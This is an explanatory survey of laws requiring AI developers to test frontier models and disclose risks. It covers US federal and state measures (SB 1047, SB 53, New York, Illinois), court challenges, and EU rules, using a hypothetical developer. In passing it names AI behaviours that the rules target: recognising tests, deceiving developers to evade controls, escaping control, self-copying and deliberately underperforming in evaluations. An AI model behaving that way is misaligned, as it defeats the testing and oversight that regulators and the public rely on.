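# Legal duties to test AI models and disclose known risks before release

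## What is a duty to test and disclose, and where did the idea come from?

A duty to test and disclose legally requires a company that builds a powerful AI model to check, before release, whether the model could contribute to serious harm, and to tell the public or a government what it finds. Lawmakers are mostly concerned with rare, large harms, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or a system acting outside its operators' control. Companies first tested for these dangers voluntarily or because they had promised to, but several jurisdictions now require them to do so.

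The duties apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, can write, program, translate or analyse data without separate training for each job, and other businesses build products on it. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers usually rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A common US threshold is 10^26 operations.

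A model's developer is the company that trains it. After training, and sometimes before the model is fully refined, the developer's staff may use it internally to write code or run experiments. The developer may later release the model through an app, through an interface that other companies' software can call, or by posting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. Some dangers arise before release, since a thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out that biosecurity rules govern work inside a laboratory even if nothing leaves it, and they want AI oversight to cover work inside companies too.

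An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software. Others measure how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its operators. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that proof that a system can complete a task is weak evidence of when it will attempt it. In red-teaming, a common kind of evaluation, testers act as attackers and try to provoke harmful behaviour. Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools and further training to bring out a model's full ability.

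Developers write two kinds of document about these tests. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which risks the developer tests for, which results trigger action, and what action follows. A transparency report, which companies usually call a system card or model card, accompanies a new model and describes its tests and risks.

### Four duties that debate runs together

"Mandatory testing" can mean any of four obligations: to test, to disclose the results, to let outsiders check, and to withhold a model that fails. A hypothetical case shows how they differ.

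Suppose a developer called Alder has just trained a model, Alder-4. One of the model's evaluations is a ten-step planning exercise, a harmless stand-in for work on a dangerous pathogen. Novices complete three steps with a search engine and six with Alder-4. Under Alder's safety framework, anything above five is unacceptable.

A duty to test obliges Alder to run the exercise, but Alder may then keep the result private and release the model. A duty to disclose obliges it to put the six in its transparency report or send it to a regulator. Alder can still release the model, though customers and journalists now know the result. If the law requires disclosure but not testing, Alder can skip the exercise and truthfully write that it has no results.

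A duty to let outsiders check means that someone who does not work for Alder examines its testing. She might audit the company's records and discover that it ran the exercise on an earlier version of the model. Or she might conduct an independent evaluation, rerunning the exercise with better prompts and getting a score of eight. A law can require either kind of check alone. Only a duty to withhold stops the release. Alder must then keep the model back until its safeguards, perhaps a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, bring the score down to five. A great deal still depends on who sets that limit, which in this example is Alder.

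California's Senate Bill 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, contained all four duties. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has the text under the title *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. If Alder-4 were that large, Alder would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would also have had to keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, publish a redacted copy of its safety protocol, and send the state's attorney general a signed yearly statement that included the outcome of the assessment. From 2026 it would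 have had to hire an outside auditor every year. It could not have released the model, or used it in-house for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, while an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained.

Under SB 1047, the auditor's job was to check whether Alder complied with the law, not to test Alder-4 again. The ban on release depended on a judgement about reasonable risk, and the bill set no fixed score that could settle a dispute.

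### Why compel companies, and why not

The case for legal duties starts from the fact that developers know things about their models that others do not. Alder's staff can study Alder-4 for months before release, while a regulator or a hospital cannot examine it. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to the energy industry, where companies did not fully share what they knew about climate change with policymakers or the public, though they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. They also cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they make public. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about the measures against them.

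Another argument for these duties is that a model can harm people who have no dealings with the company that made it. If someone uses Alder-4 to build a weapon, most of the victims will be neither Alder's shareholders nor its customers. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and a company that does not pay for a harm has too little reason to prevent it. The outsiders cannot protect themselves either, because, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of society-wide effects once a technology is in wide use. This argument supports stronger duties than the argument from ignorance does, since disclosure remedies ignorance but does not stop a company from accurately describing a risk and then imposing it on everyone else.

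The weakness of current tests gives opponents of a legal duty a good argument. Bommasani and colleagues, who favour disclosure, call current evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc". They also report evidence that models can often recognise a test, so evaluators may underestimate what a model would do in real use. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, still described systematic evaluations of the reliability of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) as limited and lacking standardisation. It adds that some faults may appear only in real use, so tests before release cannot catch them.

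The unreliability of tests is a serious objection to making release depend on a score, but a weak objection to requiring disclosure, because outsiders can discount a poor test only if the developer describes it.

Critics also regularly object to the delay and cost. Competitors can keep selling while a company tests its model, auditors charge fees, and published details may expose trade secrets or show attackers where a model is vulnerable. Bommasani and colleagues answer that developers already produce much of this information for their own use, that a company loses little by publishing what its rivals know, and that sensitive material can go to the government alone. This answer is persuasive for results that already exist, but less so when a company would have to run new tests or pay for an audit.

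The First Amendment also constrains American lawmakers by limiting the government's power to compel speech. Courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A test score fits that description better than a company's opinion that its model is safe enough.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. If lawmakers act early, their rules may be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait, the damage may already be done. Duties to test and disclose appeal to people on both sides because they produce evidence while leaving bigger decisions open.

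### From promises to law

The modern history begins in July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), by the American privacy group EPIC, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the full text, available in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), the companies committed to internal and external red-teaming for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, and for a model's capacity to copy itself. They also promised to publish a report with each significant new model, including its safety evaluations.

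The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, which included OpenAI's GPT-4. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them and did not require companies to hold back a model that tested badly. The companies meant them to last until regulation covering the same issues took effect, and when eight more firms joined that September, the administration described the commitments as a bridge to government action. Some in the industry wanted government to go further. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

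Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made one of these promises legally binding. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the largest models to give the federal government their red-team results and a description of their safety measures. Until the department set its own criteria, the rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Biden issued the requirement under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence.

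The reporting section required companies to report to the government, but it didn't require them to publish anything or prevent them from releasing a model. Until federal guidance on red-teaming existed, companies had to hand over the results of any relevant tests they had conducted. A company that had run no tests had no results to hand over, much like Alder after it skipped its exercise. A president can also revoke a predecessor's executive order, and President Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

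Developers also made promises at international summits. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

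The next summit, in Seoul, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at the start, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each company to publish a safety framework, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and assess its models against them before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. Unlike the White House text, it also committed each company to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

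That duty to withhold is a pledge, and the company chooses the threshold and the test and interprets the result. Governments were to have input "as appropriate". In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific review of AI safety, welcomed the pledge but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

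SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, was an attempt at such a measure. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, strongly opposed it. One of its most controversial provisions went beyond the four duties and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

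Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to the bill's coverage more than to the idea of testing. He argued that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions. Both objections imply that regulation should depend on actual risk instead of size, which requires evaluations good enough to measure that risk. Yet he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". Supporters of the bill thought the delay was dangerous. In a press release from the California State Senate, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto a gamble with public safety.

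Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders to propose a better approach, and their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. The report, by Bommasani and colleagues, endorsed no particular bill. Its motto was "trust but verify", meaning that the state should draw on developers' expertise, because they understand their technology best, but have others confirm their claims. The group wanted developers to publish their tests before release and to say how much time and access outside evaluators had, whether the developer paid them, and what it barred them from revealing. They also wanted legal protection for independent researchers, because companies' terms of service often forbid work that would expose dangerous flaws. They recommended protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents as well. The report's eight principles do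 not include a ban on releasing a model that fails its tests.

By then there was more evidence of danger, much of it from the companies themselves. Google had disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. These voluntary disclosures were part of the case for making disclosure mandatory, though outsiders had little way to tell what the companies had left out.

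By this time the European Union had enacted its AI Act, which includes obligations for general-purpose models. In California, Wiener wrote SB 53, a lighter successor to his vetoed bill, SB 1047. According to the law firm summary ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), SB 53 draws extensively on the working group's recommendations and omits the annual outside audits in SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

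## What do US state laws require before a model is released?

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their own safety rules, follow them, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The companies choose the tests and the limits. A California State Assembly committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and said the bill was much narrower than SB 1047. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy most of SB 53's wording, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. Only Illinois requires companies to hire an outside auditor.

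### SB 53 step by step

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a company can pass the threshold by further training a model that was originally below it. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on this second group. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer of Alder-4, is in this group.

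Alder's duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or commit a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore appears to exclude a cyberattack that a human hacker directs with Alder-4's help, however much damage it does. It also appears to exclude information that anyone could find in much the same form without an AI model.

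Alder must first write and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how Alder sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses its models against them, applies safeguards, and reviews the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house. It must also cover Alder's use of outside assessors, national and international standards, the security of unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance, and when Alder will update the framework. It must address the risks of internal use as well, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

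Alder must then "implement" and "comply with" the framework it has written. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal obligation, the biggest change from the White House and Seoul commitments. Alder must review the framework at least once a year. It may change the framework at any time, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Because the statute does not require Alder to publish before the change takes effect, it could raise a limit, release a model under the new limit, and explain the change some weeks later.

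Alder must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it makes a new frontier model available to outsiders. Every frontier developer's report must give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. An ordinary system card can serve as the report if it contains all this information.

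Alder can publish its report on the day of release, so customers and officials are not guaranteed time to read it before the model is in use. Giving outside testers access to Alder-4 does not count as release. A substantially modified version of an old model also needs a report, but Alder's own framework defines which modifications are substantial.

While Alder uses the model only in-house, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless Alder specifies another reasonable schedule. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so the public learns nothing about the model through this law at this stage.

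SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about their compliance with the framework. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. If Alder tested an early version of the model but its report describes the results as those of the final one, the exception applies only if the mistake was both honest and reasonable.

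The law does not impose a general duty to disclose every known risk. The summaries in the transparency report cover assessments that Alder made under its framework. If an engineer discovers a danger in some other way, no clause expressly requires Alder to include it in the report, although the ban on misleading statements limits what Alder can then say about the model's safety.

Alder may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

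A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, whether it occurs after release or during internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test for such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Loss of control over a model and theft of its weights count only if they cause death or injury.

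A large developer that breaks these rules, including the rules in its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause does not apply to smaller frontier developers, even though they must provide the basic report and must not mislead. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced a suit against OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. The suit alleges that the company tested advanced models without adequate safeguards.

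Outsiders will often depend on Alder's staff to tell them about a violation. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report.

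### No named test and no pass mark

SB 53 requires Alder's framework to describe how it assesses its models, so Alder has to assess them somehow, but the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment. It names no specific evaluations, and it doesn't require the ten-step planning exercise from the earlier example or any other test for help with pathogens. It also has no rules for elicitation, so Alder could give its testers an afternoon or three months.

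The law also doesn't set a score above which Alder must hold the model back. Alder-4 scored six on the exercise, and the company's limit was five. If Alder promised in its framework not to release a model that scores above the limit, releasing Alder-4 would break the law, because Alder would be breaking its own rule. If it promised only that senior managers would "consider" the result, it can release the model once they have done so. A company that makes firm commitments therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. Alder can also raise the limit to seven, as long as it publishes a justification.

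The law does not require an outside evaluator either. Alder must describe its approach to using third parties and report the extent of their involvement, which may be none.

There is a sensible reason not to write specific tests into the law. Tests for dangerous capabilities change quickly, and one chosen in 2025 might have been useless by the time the law took effect. The drawback is that the legislature called in its findings for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", yet the law standardises only the topics. Two companies can report on the same danger using different tests, different amounts of effort and different limits, so a reader will struggle to tell which model is more dangerous.

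### What New York and Illinois add

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul had complained the first version would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment replaced the original provisions with text very close to that of California's law.

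The replacement, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives more power to the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write regulations. The office may also consider further reporting or publication requirements, so developers' duties could grow without another vote in the legislature. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. They must also describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework, and file internal-use summaries every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule. Unlike SB 53, the amended act has no section on whistleblowers.

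New York also requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

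Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes registration and a 72-hour incident deadline, as in New York, and whistleblower protections, as in California. It also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and the audit become compulsory a year later. The delay to the framework makes little difference to most of the companies concerned, because California already requires a framework.

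The law's main innovation is an annual audit. Each large developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance with the law's transparency rules, including whether it follows its own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer's payment to the auditor cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. It must also have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

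The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has materially deviated, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must also send the redacted copy to state officials, who can request access to the report, but only with the same redactions.

An Illinois auditor could catch Alder testing the wrong version of Alder-4, but would not have to rerun the test and could not fail Alder for setting its limit too high. The audit makes it harder for a company to misreport what it did, but a company that follows a weak framework can still pass.

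| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| State body | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
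| Named test or pass mark | None | None | None |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Renewal every two years | Renewal every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### The First Amendment objection

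All three laws force companies to publish information, so a company could ask a court to strike them down as compelled speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the outcome can depend on which of three standards the court applies.

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely can. For commercial speech, courts use a middle standard from *Central Hudson*, which requires a substantial government interest, a law that directly advances it, and no more regulation than necessary. The easiest standard for a state to meet comes from *Zauderer*, a Supreme Court case about advertising. It requires disclosures to be "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial interest, and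 not unduly burdensome for the company.

Courts usually uphold disclosure laws under *Zauderer*, but states have found it harder to rely on that case since 2018, when the Supreme Court decided *NIFLA v. Becerra*. The Court struck down a California law that required crisis pregnancy centres to make disclosures about their services. It held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the disclosures concerned abortion, a controversial topic. Companies can now argue that even a plain fact falls outside *Zauderer* if it bears on a controversy.

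The social media company X used the First Amendment to challenge another California law, which required platforms to report how they moderated content in categories that the state had chosen, such as hate speech and misinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law in September 2024 (Gazetteer SF, *X court win guts California’s modest attempt to curb hate speech, disinformation*, 2024). The judges suggested, however, that a state could require a company to disclose its existing moderation policies.

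SB 53 resembles the permissible kind of law in some ways. Alder sets its own thresholds, runs its own assessments and reports its own results, so California does not dictate what the company says. The transparency report also contains plain facts, such as the score of six. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen does not obviously raise political disputes like those over hate speech.

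In another decision, more worrying for California, the Ninth Circuit blocked a state law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children and how they reduced those risks. The court reasoned that the law made businesses "opine on and mitigate" a risk, and that this was not commercial speech. An opponent of SB 53 could make the same argument about a summary of catastrophic risk. Alder has to judge whether its product might contribute to dozens of deaths, and experts disagree about how likely that is. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and the food chemical acrylamide because scientists disputed the danger. But in 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones, even though scientists disputed that danger too.

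Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts instead of judgements, tie disclosures to products, and avoid making companies adopt the state's view of a contested issue. By that advice, a law that required companies to report their score on a named test might be safer in one respect than SB 53, which requires an assessment.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has already brought a similar case against a different law. In late 2025 it sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their models. In the first ruling, on 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He reasoned that the disclosures were likely commercial speech because they help the public choose between companies' models (quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

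The ruling was only a partial victory for California. Bernal declined to use *Zauderer*, since the Supreme Court has rarely applied it outside misleading advertising, and used the stricter *Central Hudson* standard instead. He found it too early to say whether the law required more than necessary, and he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where it called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). California replied in July that the law regulates "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech group, filed a brief that month in favour of transparency, arguing that large technology companies control what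 the public can learn about AI systems (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

The appeal could affect SB 53, but Bernal's reasoning applies better to disclosures about training data than to disclosures about catastrophic risk. A hospital choosing between two models may want to know what data each developer used. It has less reason, as a customer, to ask whether Alder-4 could help a stranger build a weapon. Most potential victims are not customers, which strengthens the case for requiring the information but weakens its link to a commercial transaction. California could answer that many businesses do want to know whether a supplier's model might escape control or carry out cyberattacks. If a court struck down part of SB 53, such as the transparency report, the law's severability clause would keep the rest in force, so the whistleblower protections could survive.

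### Can the federal government override these laws?

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law, so Congress could pass a statute that displaces, or preempts, all three state laws. President Trump tried to weaken state AI laws without such a statute. His December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge them. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) lists the order's grounds for a challenge: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal law preempts it, or that the attorney general considers it otherwise unlawful.

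The order also required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025) quotes the instruction to identify laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which could include SB 53. States with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money. That might persuade a state to repeal its law, but Alder would have to comply until then.

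The executive order does not itself cancel any state law. As ZwillGen pointed out in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), state laws remain enforceable unless a court blocks them or Congress preempts them. The president can direct federal lawyers to challenge these laws, but the lawyers must still win in court.

On 24 April 2026, the Justice Department moved to join xAI's suit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) described this as apparently the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The department argued that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it requires companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes. That argument doesn't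 obviously apply to SB 53, which doesn't regulate discrimination. The Commerce Department's list was more than six weeks overdue when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that it was still unpublished.

A challenge to SB 53 would more likely rest on interstate commerce. Courts read the Constitution as forbidding states to discriminate against trade from other states or burden it excessively, even where Congress has not acted. Alder has one website and one version of Alder-4, so it can't sensibly publish a safety framework for California alone, and in practice California sets a rule for the whole country. But a law's effects outside the state do not by themselves make it invalid. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling certain pork, although most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere.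 SB 53 also treats Californian developers the same as others, and New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

The argument that existing federal law preempts these state laws looks even weaker, because Congress has not passed a general law on testing frontier models. The states have also tried to avoid conflict with federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and all three laws let developers follow equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents if the state has approved them. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it includes independent audits at least roughly as strict as its own.

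The policy argument for a single federal rule is stronger than the legal case against the states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws, and fifty regimes would be expensive to follow even if each one were reasonable. But so far the three frontier laws differ mainly in their deadlines, registration and audits, so a developer could meet most of their requirements with one framework and one system card. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so their laws together already come close to a national standard.

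At the Illinois signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald. Members of Congress have drafted bills, but some would also override state laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes one in the House, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another in the Senate.

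## What do the European Union, China and South Korea require?

The European Union requires developers that sell there to evaluate their most capable models, reduce the risks, and send a detailed report to a regulator. China expects public AI services to pass a numerical test of their answers. South Korea requires companies to manage the risks of very large models, but has postponed most investigations and fines.

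### The EU's two tiers

The EU's AI Act sets basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most capable. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, generally counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*.

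*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition, sets out the basic duties. A developer must keep technical documentation that covers the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also tell businesses that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The article does not require developers to publish test results. Developers that release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from the duties to keep technical documentation and inform businesses, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

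*Article 55*, as reproduced on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. A systemic risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through the products built on a model. It also has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

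The main difference between Article 55 and California's SB 53 is the duty to mitigate. SB 53 holds a company to whatever framework it has written, while Article 55 requires a company to mitigate a danger even if it has described that danger accurately.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had training compute estimates above 10^26 operations for only three models, and between 10^25 and 10^26 for about fifteen more.

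Alder, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that Alder-4 would pass it. Because companies plan their computing in advance, that deadline can fall before training ends. *Article 52*, also in the European Commission's edition, lets Alder argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. That power partly addresses Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047 that a small model may be as dangerous as a large one. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

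### From framework to release under the EU Code

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides that detail. Independent experts drafted the code with input from industry and others. Signing is voluntary, but if Alder signs, it commits to a series of steps that begin well before release.

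Alder first writes a safety framework, which, as in California, describes how it will assess and reduce risks. Alder must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest risk tier any of them has reached so far, which SB 53 does not require. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. While it develops the model, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as each time training compute reaches a certain level.

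Next comes risk identification. Every signatory must examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Alder must then look for other systemic risks, such as threats to privacy, public mental health or democratic processes, and write scenarios showing how each could cause harm. The Code's list is broader than SB 53's because it includes manipulation and sets no minimum number of deaths. It also covers a cyberattack that a human hacker directs with a model's help, which California's definition appears to exclude.

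The Code sets standards for how to evaluate a model but does not require any particular test. Alder's methods must be at least state of the art, its results must be reproducible, and some of its testing must be open-ended, to catch behaviour nobody predicted. Its testers must be at least as capable of drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. If the scenario involves skilled programmers who can retrain Alder-4, a few simple prompts are not enough. Alder must also minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms during testing. Its testers must have enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods.

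Alder then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and justify how it uses them. It must also leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something. An outsider with better prompts got Alder-4 to complete two more steps than Alder's staff did, so a model that scored exactly at the limit in Alder's own tests might be too risky.

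If the risks are not acceptable, Alder may not proceed with development, release or use until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. Unlike the three US state laws, the EU Code requires companies to withhold a model in this case. Alder still sets the risk tiers itself, as companies do under the Seoul commitments, but it has to defend them to a regulator.

Alder must send the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that explanation. The report must include all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how the testers elicited and scored them. Alder must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, because these can reveal problems that a score doesn't show. For example, if Alder-4 completed only two steps because a software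 tool kept crashing, an official could see that in the transcripts.

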